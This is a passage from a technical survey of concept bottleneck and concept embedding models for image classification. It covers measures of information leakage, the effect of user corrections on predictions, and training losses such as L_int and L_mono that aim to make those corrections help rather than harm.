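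*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) responds to this problem with the Deep Concept Reasoner, which it presents as the first interpretable model based on concept embeddings. The network uses the vectors only to build a logical rule for the input, such as "black bill and not white wing". It then applies the rule to the concepts' truth values to get the answer. A user can read the rule and see how changing a concept would affect its result, but the choice of rule still depends on uninterpretable vectors.

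### Vectors that are the same for every photograph

Vectors do not have to make the result of an edit depend on the photograph. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept two learned anchor points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent", and use the same anchors for all inputs. Their model, ProbCBM, represents a concept in a photograph as a cloud of possible vectors, a normal distribution with a mean and a spread. It draws sample vectors z from this cloud and scores each one by its distance to the anchors:

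p = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖)),

where a is a learned positive number. The closer a sample lies to z⁺, the higher its score, and the concept score is the average over the samples. A wide cloud means that the model is unsure, for instance because the bird's legs are out of view.

To correct a concept in ProbCBM, the user replaces its sampled vectors with the anchor for the chosen value. This resembles the percentile rule for logits, with a fixed vector in place of a fixed number. The replacement removes whatever the concept's old vector contained about the photograph. If a user corrects every concept, two photographs with the same concept values must therefore get the same prediction, as in a scalar CBM. How much each correction changes the prediction still depends on the photograph, which determines the starting vector, and on the other concepts, because ProbCBM chooses the species by comparing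 distances rather than adding weighted scores.

When Kim and colleagues corrected the wrongly predicted concepts in CUB, accuracy eventually reached 100 percent. It rose faster when they started with the concepts with the most uncertain predictions. CUB is a favourable case because a full set of its species-level labels can identify the species.

Without corrections, ProbCBM named 71.8 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 75.9 percent for a CEM and 70.8 percent for a standard CBM. Kim and colleagues trained the concept part before the species part, so errors in naming the species did not shape the concept vectors, whereas in a CEM they do. They attribute the gap between ProbCBM and the CEM to this choice, so the fixed anchors may not be the cause. They also acknowledge that leakage remains unsolved in their model, since the vector of any concept the user does not correct can still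 carry other information about the photograph.

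## What the embeddings carry besides the concept

A concept label records only whether a property is present, so it contains at most one bit of information. A CEM's vector for the same concept can hold far more. Researchers have tried to measure the extra information by estimating how much the representation reveals about the answer or the other concepts, and by checking whether someone could use it to recover facts that no concept covers.

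### Leakage about the answer and leakage about other concepts

Concepts-task leakage occurs when the representation of a concept contains more information about the answer than the concept's true label does. Interconcept leakage occurs when the representation contains more information about another concept than that label does. Parisini and colleagues give an example from cancer diagnosis. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated, so even the true grade reveals something about the stage, and only information beyond that counts as leakage. This leakage matters because doctors define grade and stage independently, and a grade score that partly reflects stage could mislead a doctor who reads it as grade alone.

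Two scores measure the excess. If c_i is the true label of concept i, ĉ_i is the model's prediction and Y is the answer, the basic quantities are

concepts-task excess = I(ĉ_i; Y) − I(c_i; Y)

interconcept excess = I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j).

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) averages the concepts-task excess over all concepts, and the interconcept leakage score (ICL) averages the interconcept excess over all pairs. Both are zero if the predictions contain no information beyond the concept values.

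Consider a task with two concepts where the answer is "yes" if at least one is present. If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the answer has 0.81 bits of entropy, and the true label of one concept provides 0.31 of them. Suppose the model scores every present concept 0.9, but scores an absent concept 0.4 when the answer is "yes" and 0.1 when it is "no". All its concept predictions are correct at a threshold of 0.5, but the answer can be determined from either score alone, so the concepts-task excess is 0.50 bits. This leakage about the answer also produces leakage between the concepts. The two scores share 1 bit of information, although the true labels share none. For example, a score of 0.4 for one concept means that the other must be present.

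Leakage figures from different papers are hard to compare directly because even the definitions vary. Espinosa Zarlenga compares the representation of one concept with the true label of the other, which gives an interconcept excess of 0.5 bits in this example instead of 1.

Parisini and colleagues trained three scalar models on a task with the same yes-or-no structure. In a hard CBM, the scores for the first concept lay close to 0 or 1, apart from a cluster near 0.5 for inputs the model was unsure about. A soft CBM that gave concept errors and answer errors equal weight had essentially the same concept accuracy, but its scores also varied with the answer and the other concept. When the researchers cut the weight on concept errors to 0.01, the scores were distributed more like the answers than like the concept. The leakier models also did worse when the researchers replaced their scores with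 true concept values.

To check the two leakage scores, CTL and ICL, on other tasks, the researchers measured how much accuracy is lost to leakage. They took the accuracy of a label predictor trained separately on true concept values, subtracted the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when every concept has its true value, and called the difference the intervention score. If these accuracies are 90 and 75 percent, the score is 15 points, which is the accuracy lost because the model's predictor learned to rely on extra information. The score excludes mistakes that any label predictor of the same type would make. CTL and ICL were strongly correlated with it across eight datasets, including CUB. Leakage about the answer was the main problem, and leakage between concepts was usually secondary.

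The study traces leakage in scalar models to several causes, including short concept lists, too little weight on concept errors, and a label predictor that is too simple for the task. If no weighted sum of the concepts gives the right answer, joint training can still reduce the error by having the encoder put the missing part of the answer into the concept scores.

### What the vectors contain

CTL and ICL work for single numbers because a few thousand examples are enough to estimate how one number varies with the answer. Estimating this for a vector is much harder. If a developer split each of a vector's 16 coordinates into a low half and a high half, there would be 65,536 combinations in which to count species, but CUB has only 11,788 photographs. If the vectors were spread evenly, most photographs would be alone in their combination, and those combinations would seem to identify a species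 perfectly, even if the vectors were random noise. The true label has only two values, so its estimate has almost no such error. Subtracting the label's estimate from the vector's would therefore mostly measure the number of coordinates.

Parisini and colleagues therefore use separate scores for vectors. They found that the vectors for a concept cluster by the answer and by other concepts, as well as by whether the concept itself is present. If the vectors for bill colour held only bill colour, then bill colour would explain any clustering by species.

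Putting more weight on concept errors didn't fix this. The concept scores became cleaner, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts. The concept error penalises only wrong scores, not this extra information. The vectors all come from the same hidden code, which has to represent every concept well for all the scores to be right, so better concept training may also put more information about other concepts into each vector.

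Leakage between concepts can weaken a user's corrections. In the CEM for birds, correcting "black bill" changes 16 of the 1,792 numbers that the label predictor receives. If the other 1,776 also contain information about the bill, that information stays unchanged and may outweigh the correction. When nobody intervenes, the same redundancy can help the model reach the right answer despite a wrong concept score.

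The researchers also report alignment leakage, a third kind that is specific to their analysis of CEMs. It appeared in only two datasets, CUB and an artificial one called TabularToy, so it is less well established than the other two kinds.

The paper's description of CEMs has softened over time. The 2025 preprint put these results under the heading "CEMs are not interpretable" and claimed "dramatic leakage regardless of the choice of hyperparameters". A later version changed the heading to "Leakage in CEMs". The 2026 abstract in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* calls the analysis a case study and says concepts-task leakage is present in CEMs "by design". The milder wording fits the evidence better. The measurements show that the vectors contain extra information, but whether that makes a model uninterpretable depends on what a user needs to understand. "By design" is also fair,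 since CEMs use vectors to make up for short concept lists.

### Why a good intervention curve can hide leakage

An intervention curve plots a model's accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. It can expose leakage in a scalar CBM because correcting every concept removes the extra information, and a model that relied on that information may become less accurate. Parisini and colleagues treat poor performance under intervention as certain evidence of leakage in these models, though good performance doesn't rule it out.

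A CEM can keep its extra information even after a birder has set all 112 scores. Suppose that some coordinates of c⁺ and c⁻ contain the same code e(x) for the species. The mixed vector then contains

p e(x) + (1 − p) e(x) = e(x).

The score p cancels out, so the label predictor can get the species from e(x) whatever the user does. Accuracy therefore stays high however many true values the user supplies. A model that predicted the species from correct concepts could produce the same flat, high accuracy curve.

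A rising intervention curve doesn't prove that the model reasons from concepts either, since a correction can also help by selecting the vector with better evidence about the species. RandInt may even encourage this, because each true label it supplies trains only the matching vector to identify the species. The label predictor then doesn't need to know that a black bill rules out some species and favours others.

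The intervention score also fails for CEMs. In the earlier example of four equally common species, two of which have black bills, a label predictor trained on that concept's true value can identify at most 50 percent of the birds correctly. If a CEM identifies 90 percent correctly after the correction, its intervention score is 50 − 90 = −40 points. The score is meant to measure the damage from leakage, but it has the wrong sign here because the extra information survives the correction and still improves accuracy.

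Espinosa Zarlenga views intervention curves more favourably, calling intervenability an operational test of whether a model uses concepts correctly. The test can show that a model's answers depend little on the concepts, as it did for hybrid CBMs, which made many mistakes and corrected almost none when given the true concept values. But the argument about c⁺ and c⁻ shows that success in a CEM has more than one explanation, and an accuracy curve can't be used to distinguish between them.

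He also defends leakage that he considers benign by arguing that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely define the word in a measurable way, which is fair. His claim that incomplete concept lists prevent even leak-free models from fully explaining their predictions is less convincing. A hard CBM with independent training and a short concept list will make many mistakes, but a user can trace each answer back to its binary concept values. The list still explains the model's prediction, even though it can't fully account for the true species. In a CEM, the user can't trace the answer from the concept scores even when the answer is correct.

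### Recovering facts that no concept covers

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage without intervening. Its researchers chose facts about each image that were missing from the concept list, then checked whether a small network could recover them from the model's concept representations. They call these facts nuisances. For a nuisance N, concept labels C and the full set of representations Z, their measure is

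uncertainty reduction ratio = I(N; Z | C) / H(N).

If a nuisance has 2 bits of entropy, and the representations remove half a bit of the uncertainty that remains once the concept labels are known, the ratio is 25 percent. To estimate this ratio, the researchers trained one network to predict the nuisance from the concept labels alone and another to predict it from the labels and representations together. The difference in their errors shows how much information about the nuisance the representations add.

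They looked first at nuisances that help with the task. In MPI3D, a set of artificial images of objects, the models had to identify an object's shape, and the nuisance was its setting on a horizontal axis. In Shapes3D, which shows objects in a coloured room, the task was again shape, and the nuisances were the floor and wall colours. For CIFAR-10, CUB and the animal photographs in AwA2, the researchers used some of the available attributes as concepts and the others as nuisances. The ratios, in percent, were as follows:

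| Dataset | Ordinary network | CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 |
| Shapes3D | 45.5 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 27.2 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AwA2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The paper concludes that CEMs generally keep some of the largest amounts of nuisance information, often more than an ordinary network trained without concepts. The table clearly supports this for MPI3D and CIFAR-10, where the CEM retained more than the ordinary network. On Shapes3D, the CEM retained about a third as much as the ordinary network and slightly less than the CBM, although the difference from the CBM was smaller than the variation between runs. The three models hardly differed on CUB and AwA2.

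The ratio counts only information that the concept labels leave out, so the low figures for birds and animals don't show that these models leak little. In both datasets, every member of a class has the same attribute labels, so the labels for a dozen groups of bird attributes may nearly identify the species, and with it the remaining attributes. If so, the representations can remove little further uncertainty, however much they reveal about the species.

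MPI3D is more informative because the chosen concepts are almost useless for the task. Two models that pass only hard concept values to the label predictor identified about 24 percent of the shapes correctly, while the scalar CBM reached 99.9 percent and the CEM 100 percent. Both must have gotten most of that accuracy from information beyond the concept values.

Some nuisance information is unavoidable in a model this accurate. The researchers filtered the MPI3D images so that the concepts and the horizontal setting together determined the shape. Anyone who knows the concepts and the shape therefore also knows something about the horizontal setting. But this can't explain the differences between models. The ordinary network and the CBM matched the CEM's accuracy with lower ratios, so the CEM's vectors held more nuisance information than the task required.

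The researchers also tested for facts with no bearing on the answer, where the CEM did worse:

| Dataset and irrelevant fact | Ordinary network | CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, vertical axis | 11.3 | 7.4 | 15.5 |
| Shapes3D, orientation | 42.7 | 20.6 | 40.9 |

On Shapes3D, the CEM retained twice as much information about orientation as the CBM, though slightly less about floor and wall colours. CEM training does not penalise irrelevant information. Minimal CBMs, which add such a penalty, completely removed both kinds of irrelevant information.

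Irrelevant information in an embedding doesn't necessarily harm control. If the label predictor ignores the coordinates that encode orientation, an edit that changes them won't change its prediction. Mutual information measures how much an ideal decoder could extract from a vector, but the effect of an edit depends on how this particular label predictor uses the vector. A high leakage score is therefore a reason to test how the model responds to edits, but it can't replace that test.

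### How far to trust the estimates

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another measure of leakage about the answer:

I(Y; ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | ĉ, C).

Here C stands for the true labels of all the concepts together, and ĉ for the model's representations of them. The measure is how much information ĉ adds for someone who already knows C.

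The conditional measure can disagree completely with CTL. In the earlier example with two concepts, the true labels determine the answer, so H(Y | C) is zero and the conditional measure shows no leakage. But each score contains half a bit more information about the answer than its label does. Someone who knows all the true labels would learn nothing more about the answer from the representations, yet each score still means something different from its name. CTL detects this mismatch, so it is more relevant to someone who edits one concept at a time. The conditional measure suits someone who wants to know whether a short concept list explains the model's accuracy.

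In practice, both entropies have to come from trained classifiers. One classifier predicts the answer from the true labels, and the other also receives the representations. The average penalty, −log of the probability given to the right answer, estimates the remaining uncertainty. An imperfect classifier has a higher penalty than a perfect one would, so

estimated leakage = true leakage + error without ĉ − error with ĉ.

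Suppose the true remaining uncertainty is 1 bit with or without the representations, so there is no leakage. If the classifier without the representations has a penalty of 1.05 bits and the one with them has 1.15, the estimate is −0.10 bits, even though true mutual information can't be negative. Long vectors make this more likely, because a classifier trained on a few thousand examples can easily learn accidental patterns in hundreds of extra inputs. This method can therefore miss real leakage in a CEM, while counting combinations of coordinates would exaggerate it. The uncertainty reduction ratio has the same weakness because it also relies on trained classifiers.

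Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. They varied the number of examples from 500 to 10,000 and used either 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally fell with the leakage but depended heavily on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results. Random forests, which also use decision trees, often gave negative estimates that sometimes barely changed with the leakage. The researchers also had to adjust the classifiers' confidence, since overconfident probabilities distort entropy estimates.

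These experiments used one number per concept, and in the main tests the researchers constructed those numbers directly instead of training a concept model. In a preliminary test with trained soft CBMs, measured leakage fell, as expected, when they put more weight on concept errors. They didn't test the method on real images or on vectors like those in a CEM.

A model's leakage score can depend on which part of the model the measure examines. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated CTL and ICL for several models, using one training run each. The CEM had about twice the leakage of the CBM on both scores, with a CTL of 0.098 against 0.052. ProbCBM, whose anchor vectors are the same for every input, had a slightly higher CTL of 0.108. An energy-based CBM, which learns how well concepts and answers fit together, scored only 0.002. This low score doesn't show that the model has a strict bottleneck,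 because it predicts the answer from the image and can bypass its concept predictions. In the nuisance tests on Shapes3D, the same type of model had the highest ratio of any model, 47.1 percent, because that measure examined its internal representations.

Researchers also disagree about an older measure, the oracle impurity score. Computing it involves training a small network for every pair of concepts to predict one concept's true label from the other's representation, then comparing the results with predictions from true labels. Parisini and colleagues found that the score varied widely across repeated runs on the same model, and that it was often high even for hard CBMs, which by their definition can't leak. But in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the score ranked models much as the uncertainty reduction ratio did, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90.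 These findings are compatible if the score can separate very different types of model but is too noisy to compare similar ones.

Park uses two tests that avoid estimating mutual information. One compares a model's accuracy using its own concept predictions with its accuracy using the true concept values. A drop in accuracy with the true values suggests that the model relied on something other than concept values. Park's own model passed, while a label-free CBM, which learns concepts without human annotation, leaked strongly. Like an intervention curve, this test misses leakage in CEMs, because their embeddings still carry extra information after the concepts are corrected.

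Park's other test shuffles the concept labels between training images and retrains the model. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but no longer contain any information about the image or the answer. If the retrained model still classifies images well, it must be bypassing the concepts. A CEM could do this by storing the answer in both c⁺ and c⁻, a case that intervention curves miss but this test should detect. However, the test would show only that the design allows this shortcut when the labels are useless. A CEM trained on accurate labels might rely on it much less.

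## Training a model to obey corrections, and where that fails

Leakage scores measure what a model's representations contain, but a birder wants to know what will happen when they change a concept score. Developers can directly train a model to respond well to corrections by setting concepts to their true values during training and penalising any wrong answers that follow. Espinosa Zarlenga based his defence of leaky models on this idea in a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Later that year, a reply by Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed that his conditions for harmless leakage don't guarantee helpful corrections.

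### Benign leakage and its two conditions

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can weaken corrections, especially on images unlike the training data. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information missing from a short concept list and doesn't weaken corrections.

His definition divides the representation of each concept i into a part that a correction overwrites, C̄_i, and a residual that it leaves alone, R_i. In a hybrid CBM, the overwritten parts are the concept scores and the residual is the block of unlabelled numbers. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

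sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i).

X is the photograph, Y the answer, C the true concept values and Ĉ the model's representations. The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Sufficiency requires the residual to hold everything the photograph reveals about the answer beyond the concepts. Localisation requires the overwritten part to add as much information about the answer as the true concept would.

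In the earlier example of four equally common species, two have black bills. Suppose a striped tail separates the two species in each pair. With "black bill" as the only concept, the photograph adds 1 bit of information about the species. A residual that records the tail supplies that bit, so it is sufficient. The bill score adds another bit for anyone who already knows the tail, so localisation also holds. A residual that recorded the species itself would still be sufficient, but the bill score would add nothing, so localisation would fail and correcting the bill might have no effect.

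Both conditions concern the representations, not how the label predictor uses them. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges this, citing the hybrid CBMs, which don't respond to corrections. He therefore calls benign leakage necessary but not sufficient for an accurate model that responds to corrections.

### A loss for the fully corrected model

To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the training loss:

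L_int = average over the training data of L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept encoder's output with every concept set to its true value, f is the label predictor, and L_y is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. Developers weight L_int by λ_int and add it to the ordinary loss. Computing L_int takes only a second pass through the label predictor, and adding it made training a CEM about 10 percent slower.

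The link to sufficiency takes a few steps. With the best possible label predictor, the average loss after full correction is the uncertainty that remains once the concepts and the residual are known:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second term, which is the quantity sufficiency requires. In the example with four species, L_int is 1 bit if the residual is useless and 0 if it records the tail.

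This proof assumes that a correction inserts the true value and leaves the residual alone, and it does not establish whether localisation holds. A residual that records the species would also reduce L_int to 0, and the label predictor could then ignore every correction. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to avoid this because neural networks tend to find simple solutions. Reading "black bill" from the supplied value is simpler than detecting the bill in the photograph and storing it a second time. He offers this as a hypothesis, and it seems weakest where the photograph makes the species obvious.

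He also argues that RandInt, which gives CEMs random true values during training, implicitly minimises L_int. The connection is loose, because RandInt trains the model on partly corrected concepts, while L_int trains it on fully corrected ones. With 22 concepts, RandInt sets an average of 5.5, and the chance that it sets all 22 is 0.25²², or about 6 in 100 trillion. This difference matters. Independent training of a scalar CBM is the extreme case of L_int, because its label predictor receives only true values.

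### IntCEM: learning which corrections to expect

*Learning to Receive Help* had already criticised RandInt on two grounds in 2023. RandInt penalises a wrong answer equally however many true concept values the model has received, so training doesn't specifically reward the model for improving as it gets more help. It also treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected, whereas a person with little time would correct the most useful ones first.

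The paper's alternative, the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), has the same architecture as a CEM plus a small network called the intervention policy. The policy takes the current concept vectors and a list of the concepts already corrected, and it gives each remaining concept a probability of being corrected next. A training step on CUB works as follows:

1. The program sets each group of related concepts to its true values with probability 0.25, as in RandInt.
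2. It draws a number of further corrections, T, from a range whose upper limit grows from 2 to 6 during training.
3. The policy picks these corrections one at a time, and the program applies each before the policy picks the next.
4. The program penalises wrong answers at the start and end of the sequence, with γ^T times as much weight on the end.

With γ set to 1.1, the final answer carries about 64 percent of the weight after six corrections. A separate "rollout" loss trains the policy to imitate an oracle that is given the right answer and always picks the concept whose true value would raise that answer's probability most. Training also approximates the random choice of concept with a smooth function, so errors in the final answer can adjust the policy too.

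Without corrections, IntCEM classified 78.0 percent of the CUB birds correctly, compared with 79.0 percent for a CEM. On the CelebA task, IntCEM scored 38.1 percent and the CEM 31.0 percent. With corrections, IntCEM outperformed the CEM and the scalar models on all five tasks. On CUB, an IntCEM given random corrections eventually became more accurate than a CEM given corrections chosen by the oracle. The learned policy contributed to this, since a version trained on random sequences improved less.

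IntCEM takes about 60 percent longer to train per epoch, and its vectors showed more leakage than a CEM's. It also responded more strongly to adversarial interventions, in which someone supplies misleading values, because its training makes supplied values matter more whether or not they are correct.

### What L_int changed in a hybrid model

Espinosa Zarlenga's main test was the comparison on 22 CUB concepts from earlier, between a model with 500 unlabelled numbers and an independently trained scalar CBM. The larger model was a hybrid CBM that he had trained with L_int:

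| | Hybrid CBM with L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Birds named correctly, no corrections (%) | 73.31 | 47.61 |
| Concept AUC (%) | 93.65 | 93.90 |

Concept AUC is the chance that a photograph with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 50 percent. The two models predicted concepts almost equally well. The hybrid's accuracy rose steeply as he supplied true values, and it passed the accuracy that the independent model reached with all 22 concepts corrected, which it could only do by using information beyond the concepts. The same hybrid without L_int had barely responded to corrections. However, he chose λ_int by how well corrections worked on validation photographs, so he tuned the model for the quality he was testing.

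He checked whether the hybrid used concepts as the independent model did by comparing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in both models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, while the hybrid without L_int shared 2.01 with the independent model. Five inputs picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would include, on average, about 0.05 of the independent model's five.

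This is good evidence that L_int made the label predictor rely on the named concepts. It is weaker evidence that the residual matters little, because an input's influence depends on its range as well as its weight. A concept score lies between 0 and 1, so a concept with a weight of 5 can add at most 5 to a species' total. An unlabelled number has no such limit, and one that reaches 50 with a weight of 0.2 can add 10. The hybrid also had 500 of these numbers, which could have a large combined effect even if none had a large weight. The 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that the extra information mattered a great deal.

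Another experiment used an ordinary network with no concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned a concept to each of 22 units in the second-to-last layer and trained the network with L_int, setting those units to the true concept values during the second pass. The network could still send information through its other units. After training, setting the 22 units to their true values improved the answers, and the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8 percent.

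This network received the concept labels only as supplied values for its units, which were never trained to match them. The result suggests that setting a unit can control a network even when the unit's own value doesn't reliably show whether the concept is present. A birder who set the "black bill" unit to 1 would usually help this network, but the unit's value beforehand would be a much poorer guide to the bill than the hybrid's score.

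*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) tested L_int in a different design, which also adjusts the residual when a user corrects a concept, again using 22 CUB concepts. Without L_int, corrections improved accuracy when the residual had 20 numbers but hardly changed it when the residual had 500. Adding L_int made the larger model respond to corrections about as well as the smaller one. The concept scores were similarly accurate in all versions, so poor concept predictions can't explain the difference.

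L_int can't fix a design in which corrections erase useful information. On photographs of animals, with only 9 of the 85 concepts, a jointly trained scalar CBM with L_int classified more animals correctly than an independently trained one before any corrections. When Espinosa Zarlenga supplied true concept values, the joint model's accuracy fell at first, because each true value replaced a number that also carried extra information.

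### How both conditions can hold while corrections do harm

An invented example shows what sufficiency and localisation do not settle. A model has one concept, c, which is present in half of the images, and the correct label is c. The residual is a flag, z, which is 1 for a random 10 percent of images. The encoder's concept score is ĉ = c XOR z, and the label predictor returns ĉ XOR z. XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so a flag of 1 flips the other value and a flag of 0 leaves it unchanged.

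| Share of images | c | z | ĉ | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The encoder gets the concept wrong in every flagged image, but the label predictor flips the value back, so all the answers are right. When a user corrects ĉ to the true value c and the flag stays the same, the predictor still flips it. Accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent because every correction that changes the score makes a right answer wrong.

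Both conditions hold exactly. The true concept determines the answer, so neither the photograph nor the residual adds any further information about it, and both sides of the sufficiency condition are 0. For localisation, the true concept provides 1 bit about the answer, and so does ĉ given z. The same problem can arise with an incomplete concept set. If the answer also depended on a second property that the residual passed on unchanged, both conditions would still hold and accuracy would still fall to 90 percent.

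Changing only the label predictor could not fix this model. The predictor receives ĉ = 1 and z = 1 both in the third row before the correction, where the correct output is 0, and in the fourth row after the correction, where the correct output is 1. These inputs don't indicate whether ĉ came from the encoder or from a user, so training would have to change the encoder or the residual.

L_int would push training in that direction because it penalises the wrong answers in the last column. The loss is therefore a stronger safeguard than the two conditions that motivated it. Penalising concept errors would also help, since the network already has everything it needs to compute c correctly. The example proves that the two conditions aren't enough, but ordinary training may rarely produce such a model.

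### Theorem 1 and the size of the harm

Verghese and colleagues make the same point with a formal definition of harm. Let R_S be the model's average loss after a user sets the concepts in S to their true values while the residual stays fixed, and let R_∅ be its average loss with no corrections. The intervention harm is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅.

A positive value means true information made the model worse on average. The researchers call this endpoint harm if S contains every concept and partial harm if it contains only some.

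They prove in Theorem 1 that endpoint harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof uses a known concept C and an omitted property U, which are independent and each present half the time. The answer is the number Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The encoder's estimate of C, written Ĉ, is wrong with probability p, and the residual is Z = Ĉ XOR U. The label predictor recovers U by computing Ĉ XOR Z, so its answer is Ĉ + b(Ĉ XOR Z).

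With b = 10, suppose C and U are both 1 but the encoder predicts Ĉ = 0. The residual is then 1, and the model outputs 10 when the correct answer is 11. After the user corrects Ĉ to 1, the predictor computes U as 1 XOR 1 = 0 and outputs 1. It now gets U wrong because the residual still encodes U using the original Ĉ.

The average squared error rises from p to b²p, so the harm is (b² − 1)p. The residual falls short of perfect sufficiency by the binary entropy of p,

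h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which approaches 0 as the encoder's mistakes become rarer. However small p is, a large enough b makes the harm as large as desired. If p is 0.01, for example, the shortfall is only 0.08 bits, but with b = 100 the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 100.

"Arbitrarily large" is less alarming than it sounds for a task such as naming birds, because the model in the proof answers wrongly with the same probability p before and after the correction. Only the size of its mistakes grows, and that size depends on a scale that can be chosen freely in the proof. The theorem is also slightly weaker than the paper's summary of it, since sufficiency holds only approximately. The example with the flag avoids both limitations, because its conditions hold exactly and its accuracy falls.

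The disagreement with Espinosa Zarlenga's position paper is therefore narrower than it first appears. He had already written that no property of the representations alone could make a model respond well to corrections. The theorem proves this and shows that the response can be harmful as well as weak.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

A more practical problem is that L_int measures the model's performance only after every concept has been corrected, but a birder facing 112 concepts will probably correct two or three.

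Partial corrections can do harm even in a plain scalar model. Suppose the right species leads its closest rival by

1 − 3 × (black crown score) + 3 × (black bill score).

The bird has both features, but its head is in shadow and the model scores both as 0. The two mistakes cancel out, leaving a lead of 1 and the right answer. If the birder corrects only the crown, the lead becomes −2 and the answer is wrong. Correcting the bill as well brings the lead back to 1. L_int doesn't penalize this failure, because the fully corrected answer is right. A model that updated related concepts together might avoid the problem, since a black crown makes a black bill more likely in many species.

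Verghese and colleagues looked for partial harm in hybrid CBMs trained on CUB. They built 80 sets of 50 concepts, chosen to range from fairly informative about the species to much less so. Their models used image features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, and had a residual of 32 numbers. For each model, they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and measured the average loss on the test photographs after every step. They counted an order as harmful if the loss after any intermediate step exceeded its starting value by more than 0.00000001.

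As intended, L_int reduced endpoint harm on average, from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so full correction now helped slightly. But 91.2 percent of the correction orders still had at least one harmful step. Harm was generally greater when the concepts left more of the species unexplained. The researchers suggest that such models come to rely on particular combinations of scores and residual, and that changing only the scores gives the label predictor combinations that did not occur in training.

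The 91.2 percent figure uses a very low threshold for harm. The worst partial harm in these models averaged 0.0054, which is like lowering the probability given to the right species from 50 to 49.7 percent. But the loss is an average, so a step that doesn't count as harmful could still turn a birder's right answer into a wrong one.

The labels may also cause some of the harm. Verghese and colleagues supplied CUB's noisy labels for individual images instead of a majority vote for each species, so some of their "true" values were presumably wrong.

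### A penalty on every step that raises the loss

To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss, L_mono. During training, the program picks a random set of concepts S to correct, then one more concept i, and compares the model's loss ℓ before and after the extra correction:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S).

If correcting the crown raises the loss on a photograph from 0.3 to 2.1, the penalty for that step is 1.8. If correcting the bill then lowers the loss back to 0.3, that step has no penalty. If no correction ever raised the average loss, no order of corrections could be harmful on average.

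The 50 concepts allow too many combinations to check, so the program samples five steps for each batch of training images. It lets L_mono change only the residual and the label predictor. If L_mono could also change the concept scores, the encoder could reduce the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

On CUB, adding L_mono to L_int reduced the share of correction orders with a harmful step from 91.2 to 51.4 percent, and the average worst partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78 percent. In simulations with five known concepts, where the researchers could check all 120 correction orders, L_int mainly reduced endpoint harm and L_mono mainly reduced partial harm.

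All of these models are hybrid CBMs, so the figures don't carry over directly to CEMs, where a correction can also change the extra information. A CEM could still reproduce the example with the flag, but only if both of its vectors contained z, so that the label predictor could flip whichever one the score selected. RandInt would discourage this, because the flipped answers would be wrong during training. Experiments on hybrids can't show how often partial harm occurs in CEMs.

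### Less harm can mean less response

A model that does not respond to corrections has zero intervention harm. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) examines how much of the improvement from L_mono comes from such unresponsiveness. It separates two averages that intervention harm combines. One counts only increases in loss after a correction, and the other, the useful gain, counts only decreases. If a correction raises the loss by 0.1 on one photograph and lowers it by 0.4 on another, the first average is 0.05 and the useful gain is 0.2. A model that responds more weakly to corrections would usually have lower values for both.

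The researchers repeated the CUB experiment with 80 newly generated concept sets and got nearly the same reduction in harm. They then looked at the loss itself, which Verghese and colleagues had not reported. In all 80 sets, the models with L_mono had a higher loss before corrections, during them and after all the concepts were corrected. The difference was about 0.005 after the researchers adjusted each model's overall confidence.

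Almost all of that difference was there before anyone corrected a concept. Harm is measured as the increase from the uncorrected loss, so a model that starts with a higher loss appears to be harmed less. For example, if a correction moves one model's loss from 0.70 to 0.71 and another's from 0.72 to 0.71, it counts as harmful in the first model and helpful in the second, although the corrected predictions are equally good.

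In another experiment, the researchers removed this effect by freezing the uncorrected predictions, the concept scores and the residual, and training only the weights that determine how a correction changes the species totals. With the L_mono penalty, single corrections did 8.5 percent as much harm as without it, but they also brought only 9.3 percent of the useful gain, because the penalty had made the model respond far less to all corrections.

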